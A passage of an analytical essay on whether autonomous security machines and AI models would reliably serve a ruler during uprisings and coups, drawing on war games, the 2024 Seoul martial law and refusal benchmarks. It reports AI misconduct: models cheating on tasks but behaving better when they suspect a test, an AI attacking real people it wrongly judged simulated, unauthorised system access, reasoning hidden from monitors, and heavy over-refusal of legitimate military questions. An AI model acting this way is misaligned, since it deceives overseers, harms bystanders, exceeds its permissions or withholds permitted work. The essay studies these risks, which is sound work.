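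Kallenborn suspects that the unreliability of autonomous weapons favours defenders, who can alter the terrain to cause problems for an attacker. He mentions that a few stickers on a stop sign have been enough to mislead a self-driving car. A crowd that has held a square for a week is a defender, since it decides where the tents, banners and barricades go. It can also share a trick by phone within minutes, while engineers have to test any change to the software first. If a protest movement lasted months, the engineers could catch up by training the software on each new trick, but they would have no time to do so if the government's survival were decided in one night.

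Mutinous troops would be much tougher opponents. Armies own jammers and anti-drone weapons, which the war in Ukraine has made ordinary equipment. Jamming can cut a machine off from its operators just when its orders are most likely to change. Mutineers and loyal units also wear the same uniforms and drive the same vehicles, which the software has learned to treat as friendly, and some mutineers may have maintained the machines. Kallenborn warns that, at the extreme, manipulation could make an autonomous weapon fire on its own side. A rebel signals regiment might be able to do this, though a crowd with kites is unlikely to.

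### Language models in simulated crises

A ruler might also let a language model, like those behind chatbots, make larger decisions, such as when to clear a street and when to pull back. No one has tested this in a real uprising, so the evidence comes from games.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a fictional US-China confrontation over Taiwan and asked for advice to the president. They collected 20 answers at a time to the same question and compared them in pairs, using a score that is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gives about 0.08, while changing the meaning but keeping the wording close gives about 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or higher as a real difference in content. All five models were inconsistent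 by this standard, and no two answers from any of them amounted to the same advice.

Some of the inconsistency came from a setting called temperature, which makes a model choose its words partly at random. But when Shrivastava and colleagues turned the randomness off and asked the same question in different words, most of the models could vary their answers even more than they had with it on. Wording would also vary in a palace under siege, where a frightened minister and a calm general would describe the same street very differently.

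All five models are now obsolete. Inconsistent advice can still be good, since two competent staff officers may also disagree. But inconsistency is more dangerous if hundreds of units each consult a copy of the same model, because one column might advance while the one beside it withdraws.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models, though companies have since replaced those too. In 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

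GPT-5.2 was passive and lost all four of its games against the other models when the scenario had no deadline, but it won six out of eight when there was one. Payne scored escalation on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached 1,000 twice, both times only because the game's random accidents raised a lower choice to that level. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed.

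After GPT-5.2 held back turn after turn, the models playing against it predicted that it would continue to do so, and lost. A ruler's engineers could make the same mistake. If they tested a model in exercises without a time limit, they could conclude that it was almost too restrained, but real crises often come with deadlines, as Xu's order did.

None of the three models ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Their mildest choice was to return to the start line, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices. China's leaders did something similar when they withdrew the troops in May 1989, which gave them time to prepare the second attempt. A system that hardly ever pulls back could be a liability even to a ruler who has no objection to violence.

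Games like these can show that a behaviour is possible and suggest what triggers it. A ruler cannot use them to estimate how often it would happen to him, because nobody gets hurt in a game and the scenario's writer chooses which facts the model is given. Payne's models were also running nuclear states, not facing crowds. There is no real uprising against which to check a war game, whereas Morgan and colleagues could check their simulation against a real robot arm.

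### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can't rehearse every situation, so they rely on a model's learned behaviour carrying over to new ones. A ruler would depend on loyalty carrying over in the same way that most developers depend on ethics doing so.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that good behaviour learned in one kind of situation can carry over to very different ones. Anthropic researchers trained older versions of the company's model, Claude, to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. In tests on fictional dilemmas where the model itself could misbehave, its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not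 the results of separate audits.

If a ruler drills his machines on staged riots, the drilling might improve little except their performance in staged riots. He could try to teach them the reasons for loyalty instead, but it is unclear how well that would work. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many good arguments for not hurting people and fewer for shooting them on one man's orders.

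Other evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what goes on inside its models, and its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found some kinds of training that carry over in controlled experiments, while Lindsey was describing what often happens across the company's work. But developers cannot reliably tell in advance which result they will get. Lindsey says one reason for the team's work is the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. If the company that built the model still finds this hard, an interior ministry that bought or stole it would find it harder.

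### When a machine suspects a test

A rehearsal is also poor evidence if the machine detects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

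A model can notice a test without behaving differently. Anthropic's investigators looked inside Mythos 5.2 during its audits and connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for another recent model, Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

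A small experiment on a related model, Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. With a line added at the top stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, so the contrast between the two versions matters more than the exact figures. If a police robot behaved like Fable 5.2, a ruler who watched it in an exercise with hired actors would see about a fifth of the misconduct that would occur in the street.

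Models also make the opposite mistake and take real people for simulated ones. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation and found that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A machine that mistook a real crowd for an exercise might gas people its commander had told it to leave alone.

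Armies have always had a version of this problem, because soldiers know when they are on an exercise. Engineers can copy a program and run it through the same simulated riot a thousand times, but if the program recognises the riot as a test, all thousand runs may show only how it behaves in tests. This applies to systems built around advanced language models. A small image classifier on a drone cannot detect whether it is being tested, and a ruler might prefer it for that reason.

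### Not reliable enough for whom?

The best-known public argument about the reliability of such weapons began as a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, one of which was fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, but he thought such weapons might yet prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

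The Pentagon's public position was closer to Amodei's than their quarrel suggests. *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026) quoted the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, as denying any interest in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But Parnell also insisted that the military would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Neither man claimed that the models were ready to fight alone, but they disagreed about who should decide when they were.

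Amodei's judgement carries some weight, because he knows his company's models well and was risking a government contract by describing their limits. But he was asking whether they were reliable enough not to endanger American soldiers and civilians. A ruler who doesn't mind endangering civilians could judge the same models reliable enough.

The day after the statement, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The models have since become much more capable, but the unpredictability that worried Amodei remains. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In December, AISI said developers still could not guarantee that AI systems would always behave as intended.

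Finding out why autonomous security machines misbehave may be getting harder. Developers often check on a model by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. According to Lindsey, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a machine built on such a model held its fire in front of a crowd, its commander might have little written reasoning to help him tell whether it had misunderstood the order or refused it.

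## Whose orders count when authority is disputed

Before concluding that a machine has refused an order, a commander must be sure that he had the authority to give it and that it could only mean what he intended. Nobody raises these questions on a quiet day, but in a crisis orders can conflict. If a night porter's employer has told him to let nobody in and a fire officer then shouts at him to open the door, he has to disobey one of them.

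Soldiers can't simply follow orders when two people with a claim to command them want opposite things. A single commander can create the same problem by giving a vague order, as when China's leaders approved live fire in 1989 without saying whether to aim at anyone. An order can also be clear but its legality disputed, so that the officer who carries it out counts as loyal if the government survives and as a criminal if it falls. In all these cases, soldiers are obeying someone's interpretation of an order, and someone else with a credible claim to authority can call the same act mutiny.

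Forethought lists questions that the designers of an autonomous military system would have to answer. How much legal risk should it accept? What should it do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal, or when it knows too little to judge? In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and there is no time to argue. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. In some situations, the robots then carry out his illegal orders.

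In April 2025, Forethought still described military AI systems as only following instructions, with their human operators responsible for keeping within the law. Without those operators, someone has to specify in writing whether the law or the commander-in-chief's orders take priority. Leaving this out is risky for the head of state too, because he cannot know whether the system will follow its training to obey him or its training to obey the law when he needs it. In December 2024, a president learned how human soldiers behave when they owe loyalty to both the law and their commander-in-chief.

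### Six hours in Seoul

Shortly before 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and acting against the state. The army chief of staff became martial law commander. His first proclamation, in force from 11 p.m., banned rallies, strikes and all political activity, including the Assembly's.

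South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. It then allows special measures affecting the press, public meetings, the executive and the courts, but mentions none against the legislature, the National Assembly. The president must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. The Assembly has 300 members, so it could force the president to lift martial law only if at least 151 of them could get into the chamber.

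Police closed the gates. A little after eleven, they considered the law and let lawmakers through. About half an hour later, they closed the gates again because the proclamation had been issued. Lawmakers climbed the fence. Special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight. Some of them broke windows to get into the main building, where staff had piled up furniture and sprayed them with fire extinguishers.

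Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon telephoned him at about half past midnight, said there was no quorum yet, and told him to break down the door and drag out the people inside. Kwak's soldiers never forced their way into the chamber. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that his general had given him a similar order, and that he told the reinforcements on their way not to cross the river. Counterintelligence officers with orders to take servers from the election commission held back after military lawyers objected.

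Just after 1 a.m., lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The troops began to leave the Assembly, but Yoon did not announce that he was lifting martial law until about 4:30 a.m.

Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. His former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, testified that the order had been to pull out "agents", meaning the troops, and that Kwak had misunderstood. The Korean words for agents and lawmakers, *yowon* and *uiwon*, sound alike. In April 2025 all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove Yoon from office, finding that he had ordered commanders to drag lawmakers out. They also found that a five-minute gathering of ministers before the declaration was not a proper cabinet discussion. They concluded that the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their task passively.

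Most of the soldiers acted passively, neither mutinying nor doing what Yoon wanted. They arrived, broke some windows and then proceeded slowly, which they could defend afterwards to whichever side won.

### Three machines at the same gates

Suppose Yoon had sent machines with the same physical abilities as the soldiers, and their designers had decided in advance how they would handle disputed authority. One design obeys the head of state. Another follows its own interpretation of the law. The third does nothing when authorities conflict, and in the table it recognises a conflict only when another constitutional body has formally decided against the president.

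| | Obeys the head of state | Obeys the law as it reads it | Does nothing when authorities conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon declares martial law, about 10.30 p.m. | Deploys | Probably deploys | Deploys |
| The proclamation bans the Assembly's activities, 11 p.m. | Seals the gates | Lets lawmakers in, may disperse the crowd outside | Seals the gates |
| Yoon orders the chamber cleared, about 12.30 a.m. | Clears it | Refuses | Clears it |
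| The Assembly's vote, about 1 a.m. | Probably never takes place | Takes place | Probably never takes place |

A machine that obeyed the head of state would have given Yoon the best chance of succeeding that night, but it would still have had to work out whom to remove. "The people inside" included lawmakers, their staff and Yoon's own troops. If the defence minister's account were true, a machine that misheard one syllable would have done the opposite of what the president wanted. A more careful machine could have asked Yoon to confirm, but a president may not want to state such an order explicitly, especially to one that keeps a record. The vague wording let Yoon deny the order afterwards, but machines are most likely to get vague orders wrong.

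"Head of state" is also an office, and it soon changed hands. On 14 December the Assembly impeached Yoon, which suspended his powers and made the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, acting president. On 27 December it impeached Han too, by 192 votes. Han's supporters argued that impeaching an acting president took 200 votes, while the speaker ruled that 151 were enough. A machine loyal to the head of state would have had to decide that evening which threshold applied to know whose orders to follow, and the Constitutional Court did not settle the question until March. Yoon would presumably have preferred machines loyal to him personally, which would not have faced this question and would have let him ignore his impeachment.

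The law-following machine would have refused to help Yoon close the Assembly or arrest its members at the most important moment. The constitution clearly gave him no power to close the Assembly, and the Martial Law Act protects its members from arrest unless they are caught committing a crime. But the same machine might have been useful to him earlier. At 10.30 it could not have detected that the ministers had met for only five minutes, so it would probably have treated the declaration as valid. Martial law allows restrictions on public meetings, so the machine could then have cleared away the people outside the gates, who were obstructing the soldiers and helping lawmakers over the fence. The court later gave those people much of the credit.

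After the vote, an autonomous force would also have had to decide whether martial law still applied. The speaker declared it void, but the constitution says the president must lift it, and he did not do so for more than three hours. A careful lawyer could have argued that it was still in force during that time. The police had already read the law in two different ways within half an hour. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications good enough to persuade a machine to support a coup. Yoon's attempt was too hurried for that, but a president with months to prepare could have the arguments ready.

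If the machine does nothing when orders conflict, the outcome depends on what counts as a conflict. If it waits for a formal decision, as in the table, it spends two and a half hours helping to prevent the vote that would have stopped it. If it stops as soon as any important politician objects, Yoon loses almost immediately, because the leaders of both main parties condemned the declaration that evening. But then any opposition leader could stop the country's security forces by objecting, even under a good president.

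A robot that does nothing when authority is disputed can still favor one side, since a robot that freezes in a gateway still blocks the gate. Yoon needed to get people out of a building by a deadline, so inaction would have defeated him. But a ruler whose machines already surrounded parliament might be content for them to stop moving.

### Algiers, 1961

In the Algiers putsch of 1961, French soldiers received conflicting orders from rebel generals and the president. On the night of 21 April, paratroopers under Maurice Challe and other retired French generals seized the city to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. They arrested the commander-in-chief there, Fernand Gambiez. Two days later, de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade every soldier to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts heard him on transistor radios, most of the army did not join the putsch,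 and it collapsed within days.

A machine that obeyed the head of state would have defended the constitution in Algiers in 1961 but helped President Yoon violate it in Seoul in 2024. One that obeyed its nearest commander would have served the putschists in Algiers. Doing nothing would have defeated Yoon's plan, and it was all de Gaulle needed from most of his army. Whoever chooses the design has to guess in advance whether a coup will come from the head of state or from military commanders.

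Gambiez later helped to draft a new French military code, which forbids soldiers to follow orders that amount to crimes against the constitution, the security of the state or public order. Soldiers who follow such orders can face a court martial. TIME suggested that de Gaulle may have had the 1961 mutiny in mind, when the generals got junior officers to carry out their orders. Some veterans criticized the rule. Pierre Gallois, a retired air force general, thought it was fine but not "for soldiers at war". Another veteran imagined a nuclear bomber pilot who would not drop his bomb until somebody assured him that there was no school, hospital or church below.

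The rule works best when the illegality is obvious, as it was for conscripts in Algeria in 1961, after President de Gaulle said in a broadcast whose orders were illegal. A machine could also act on such a broadcast, but it would have to establish that the broadcast was not synthetic, which the conscripts did not have to worry about.

### Should machines refuse?

Some people want AI systems to do what Colonel Cho did. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Anthropic's model, Claude, to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed. They want it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

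To judge legitimacy, the model should consider whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or the press can still check the power, and whether those involved are acting openly. Yoon at least made his declaration openly, on television, but his telephone call to Kwak did badly on all three criteria. Askell and colleagues also address the president with well-prepared arguments. If Claude is persuaded that helping one party gain outsized power would be good, it should treat this as a strong sign that somebody has manipulated it.

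They are much more cautious about what the model should do next. A model often lacks context, may be unable to check what it hears or consult anyone, and may be deceived by someone who wants it to intervene. Its mistakes can also recur across many conversations. They therefore want it to raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. It should preferably decline before starting, as a surgeon with doubts about an operation should. It may object on grounds of conscience, but must not resist when its legitimate overseers try to stop it.

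The surgeon's rule is hard to apply to the night in Seoul. The soldiers were already inside the building by the time Yoon called Kwak. A machine that had seen no reason to refuse guard duty at eleven would have had to refuse halfway through the operation, with armed units in the corridors.

In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two lead authors, compared this kind of refusal to a boycott. The model may refuse to work, but it may not sabotage anything or try to escape. He pointed out that this is still a lot of power, because a boycott is stronger when the boycotters do more of the work. AI systems that did all of an institution's work might be able to shut it down just by refusing to help. That would worry a ruler with a fully automated police force, and it should also worry an elected government with one.

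The constitution applies only to Anthropic's mainline models for general use. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, considers this exclusion extraordinary, because the constitution's comparison with a soldier then doesn't cover the models that armies use. Anthropic confirmed to a reporter that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. Abiri notes that in the company's dispute with the Pentagon, its limits were in a contract. He also objects that a team in San Francisco decided what counts as legitimate for people in dozens of countries, none of whom had voted on it. He is plainly right about the exclusion. His second objection is a good argument about who should write such rules, but a refusal to drag lawmakers out of a parliament would protect them whoever had written the rule.

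*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would take the standard from existing law. It argues that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should be designed to refuse illegal actions. An agent without this design would be what the paper calls an AI henchman, which obeys the law only to the extent that its boss might get caught. The threat of prison can deter human officials from breaking the law, but not a machine. The danger extends beyond presidents. If an AI prison warden tricked the medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, the prisoner might have nobody to sue.

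Older proposals of this sort required programmers to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because models can read statutes, follow changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. *The Law-Following AI Framework (2025)* accepts much of this argument but objects that a deep learning system isn't code in the usual sense, so its developers can't write a rule into it and be certain that it will always follow it.

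Rulers make laws, which is the greater difficulty for anyone hoping to stop a dictator. In Seoul the constitution favoured the Assembly, but a ruler who had already rewritten the constitution and replaced the judges could order a law-following machine to close parliament, and the machine might detect nothing illegal in the order. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes a related weakness in language models, which refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Askell and colleagues anticipate the problem of rulers changing the law, and want Claude to support checks on power whether or not the law requires them. But then it is again unclear whose judgement the machine is using.

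Grimal and Pollard's 2021 paper on war, *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, goes further than either of these proposals. They imagine an advanced robot that checks every order in several stages. It would reject illegal orders, and also legal ones if it detected that the commander was acting out of a human failing such as revenge or self-preservation. A president about to lose power could easily have such a motive. They also show that existing standards for soldiers differ widely. An American soldier may disobey only an order that is clearly unlawful, while in Germany an order must be compatible with human dignity and serve a military purpose. A robot built to the American standard might have helped to seal the gates in Seoul and refused only to clear the chamber, whereas one built to the German standard could have objected earlier.

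Their favourite comparison is with an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error. They admit in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system grounded Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet. It had pushed the noses of two airliners down when neither was stalling, and the pilots could not overcome it.

### When the refusal is the mistake

A machine that can refuse unlawful orders may also refuse lawful ones, and if unlawful orders are rare, most of the orders it refuses may be lawful. Suppose a force receives 1,000 orders, one of which is unlawful, and its machines judge legality correctly 95 per cent of the time. They will probably refuse the unlawful order, but they will also refuse about 50 lawful ones, some of which may be orders to rescue people or to protect a crowd from attack.

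One reply is to follow the American standard and have the machine refuse only flagrantly illegal orders. This would prevent most of the 50 mistakes. The machine would also obey any order whose illegality a clever lawyer could cast doubt on, but it would still refuse an order to drag lawmakers out of their chamber. Another reply is that wrongly obeying an order is worse than wrongly refusing one, because a commander can repeat a refused order but nobody can undo a shooting. This is persuasive for a protest, where waiting is usually possible, and much less so for an armed attack on the police.

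A human could also review each refusal and overrule the machine. But after approving 50 overrides for good reasons, the reviewer may approve the next one out of habit. And if the ruler appoints the reviewer, the machine's refusal protects people only as long as the reviewer is willing to uphold it.

According to the subtitle of *'I'm afraid I can't do that'*, an August 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by the military technology writer Arthur Holland Michel, armies must either show that ethical killer robots are possible without the ability to say no, or find a safe way to let robots refuse while keeping humans in the loop. His later essay, *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, objects that a person whom a machine prevents from breaking the law is neither complying with it nor violating it, because he has lost the ability to follow it deliberately.

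He concedes that the practical consequences may be the same, and those are what matter to the people facing the machine. A machine that refused Yoon's orders would not have made him law-abiding, but the Assembly could still have voted. The argument is more convincing when applied to the officers between the leader and the machine. Colonel Cho had to decide for himself whether to send the reinforcements across the river. The machine will not catch every illegal order, and officers who expect it to may lose the habit of asking whether orders are legal.

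### What models refuse in tests

Public tests of refusal have used language models that answer questions, and none of those covered here put a model in control of an armed machine. They are still the best available evidence about whether the dispositions described in these proposals exist.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically and commonly ask and that an AI model was likely to consider unsafe. The paper counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined for reasons of safety or policy, and as a deflection if it changed the subject or gave only a generic answer.

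| Model | Refused | Deflected | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26% | 6% | 67% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45% | 13% | 39% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 98% | 0% | 2% |

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary ones refuse too much. The veterans also picked questions likely to prompt refusals, so the figures are a poor guide to how often soldiers would meet one in routine work. But the models differed strikingly, and Grok refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering. One of EdgeRunner's own military models refused 97 per cent of the questions, the same share as the OpenAI model it was adapted from, so a buyer who adapts another developer's model can evidently inherit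 its tendency to refuse.

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, found that outright refusals were rare. They gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three options, about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best models answered about 95 per cent correctly and the worst 81 per cent. Scores were generally lower on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. The obvious reason they found far fewer refusals than EdgeRunner is that they had screened their questions to avoid violence, whereas the veterans had looked for questions that might set off a refusal.

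The few refusals tended to occur on high-stakes questions, such as when a unit may open fire. Words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger the safety training of two models, even though the questions were about applying the rules correctly. A commander would find these refusals more frustrating than a predictable, principled refusal to shoot at peaceful protesters, because he could hardly foresee that a particular verb would cause them.

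Both of these tests used legitimate questions, so they don't show how a model would treat an unlawful order. Such an order may also be hard to recognise. Yoon did not describe his order as unconstitutional, and the officers who received it had to work that out.

Newer tests come closer to measuring how models handle disputed authority. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears (2026)* uses 96 requests for help with authoritarian projects, twelve each in categories such as military coups, suppressing the opposition and building a surveillance state. It also examines whether models refuse ordinary political criticism and whether they still refuse when a request is reworded. Its subtitle refers to authoritarian information control reproducing itself in a model's guardrails. Refusal can serve a ruler in this way, because a model trained under a dictatorship may refuse to help the dictator's critics.

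*PowerBench (2026)* measures how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on the user's nationality or language, or on whether the user is a person or an AI agent. It cites an earlier experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, in which eight models generally favoured democratic leaders. The models, including those developed in the United States, became more favourable to authoritarian figures when the prompts were in Mandarin. Whom a machine treats as a legitimate authority might therefore depend partly on the language its commander uses.

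Developers can make a model refuse much less often, so the refusal rates of public models apply mainly to a ruler who buys his machines from a company with its own rules.

### What a ruler cannot train away

A ruler who trains his own system avoids most of the refusals in these tests. No company decides what his machines may do, and no published document compares them to a conscientious soldier. He can rank his orders above the law, the parliament and the courts, which settles the question that Forethought's imaginary developers left open. He may not entirely succeed, because loyalty may carry over to new situations as unevenly as ethics does. But suppose he does, and the machines' only goal is to do what he wants.

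Machines that defer to one leader must still verify that an order comes from him. The more completely they defer to him, the more anyone gains by impersonating him, and his rivals have the most reason to try during a coup. But if the identity checks are strict, the machines may reject a genuine order because he is calling from a borrowed phone while fleeing.

Autonomous security forces also have to know what a ruler means by an order. Rulers give vague orders because they are in a hurry, don't know what is happening in the street, or want somebody else to take the blame. An instruction to "restore order" by morning might mean making arrests or shooting people, and the ruler may not have decided which. Training can teach a machine to guess what he would probably say, but it can't reveal a preference he hasn't formed. If the machines ask him each time, then in a crisis across twenty cities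 they will be left waiting for his answers.

The ruler may also change his mind. Suppose he orders the machines to clear a square, loses contact with them, and an hour later agrees to negotiate with the people in it. The machines could keep following his last order, or they could stop if they pick up radio reports of the talks and infer that he no longer wants the square cleared. Human officers face the same choice, but they can usually wait to see how the dispute is going before they act. Programmers could make the machines do the same, but the ruler's force would then hesitate when his position looked weak.

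A ruler cannot direct thousands of machines by himself. He has to let a minister or a general give orders in his name, and the machines must then decide how far that authority extends. If he is ill, under arrest or out of reach, his son and his interior minister may both claim to speak for him. An instruction to obey the ruler doesn't specify which of them the machines should believe. He may also have deliberately avoided naming a successor, because that person would have been a threat to him.

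## When many machines fail at once

If a ruler's son and his interior minister both claim to speak for him, human officers will probably split between them. Machines that run the same software on the same information will probably all obey the same man, which keeps the force united but possibly behind the wrong person.

In a common-cause failure, many units fail together because they share software, data, communications or commands. Human armies have such failures too. De Gaulle's broadcast in 1961 reached conscripts across Algeria at the same moment, and the putsch's leaders lost most of the soldiers they needed. But identical machines have more in common than soldiers do, and an average success rate does not measure the risk that they will fail together.

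### Two forces with the same average

In an illustrative case, a ruler has 1,000 machines, each of which does what he wants in 95 per cent of crises. If the failures are independent, because one machine has a flat battery and another a cracked lens, about 950 machines will work in any crisis. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number usually strays from its average, is √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 7. The ruler will almost always have between 930 and 970 working machines, and fewer than 900 less than once in a billion crises.

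Suppose instead that the machines have no faults of their own but share one fault, which stops all of them in 5 per cent of crises. The average number working is still 950, and each machine is still 95 per cent reliable. But the ruler has all 1,000 machines in 19 out of 20 crises, on average, and none in the other. Over 20 crises, the chance of at least one total failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

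Real forces lie somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two machines' failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together), the standard deviation for *n* machines with reliability *r* is

√(*n* × *r* × (1 − *r*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]).

Suppose a force has 1,000 machines, each with a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of the number that fail is about 7. A correlation of only 0.1 between failures raises it to about 69. The share of machines that fail then varies as much as it would in a force of ten independent machines, and buying another 9,000 machines would barely change that.

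A tester can measure the 95 per cent by running one machine through many trials, but to find out which of these forces he has, he would have to watch many machines in the same crisis.

### The San Francisco blackout

Robotaxis in San Francisco had this kind of problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) described Waymo's driverless cars stopping abruptly, some in the middle of junctions, while other drivers swerved around them.

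According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have found nothing wrong.

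Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

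Even short stops did harm. SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). In March 2026, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

A pool of operators that is large enough for a normal day can be far too small in a crisis. Suppose 1,000 machines share 30 operators, who each take a minute to answer a request and so can answer 30 requests a minute between them. If every machine asks once an hour, about 17 requests arrive each minute and the operators keep up easily. If every machine needs an answer after ten minutes of work, the operators can keep only about 300 machines working. The other 700 stand idle waiting for answers, even though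 they are in working order.

Stopped machines also get in the way of working ones. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. To clear the jam, staff might have to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the system for assisting the cars handles each one separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. Because the cars share software, one update can correct the whole fleet, but only after engineers know about the fault. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the traffic after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026, and that several ran out of battery. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls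 on State* (2026), the mayor complained that the cars had struggled with the growing crowds even before the fireworks began. Waymo could learn from both episodes and keep operating, but a ruler whose machines stopped during an uprising might be overthrown before engineers could update them.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

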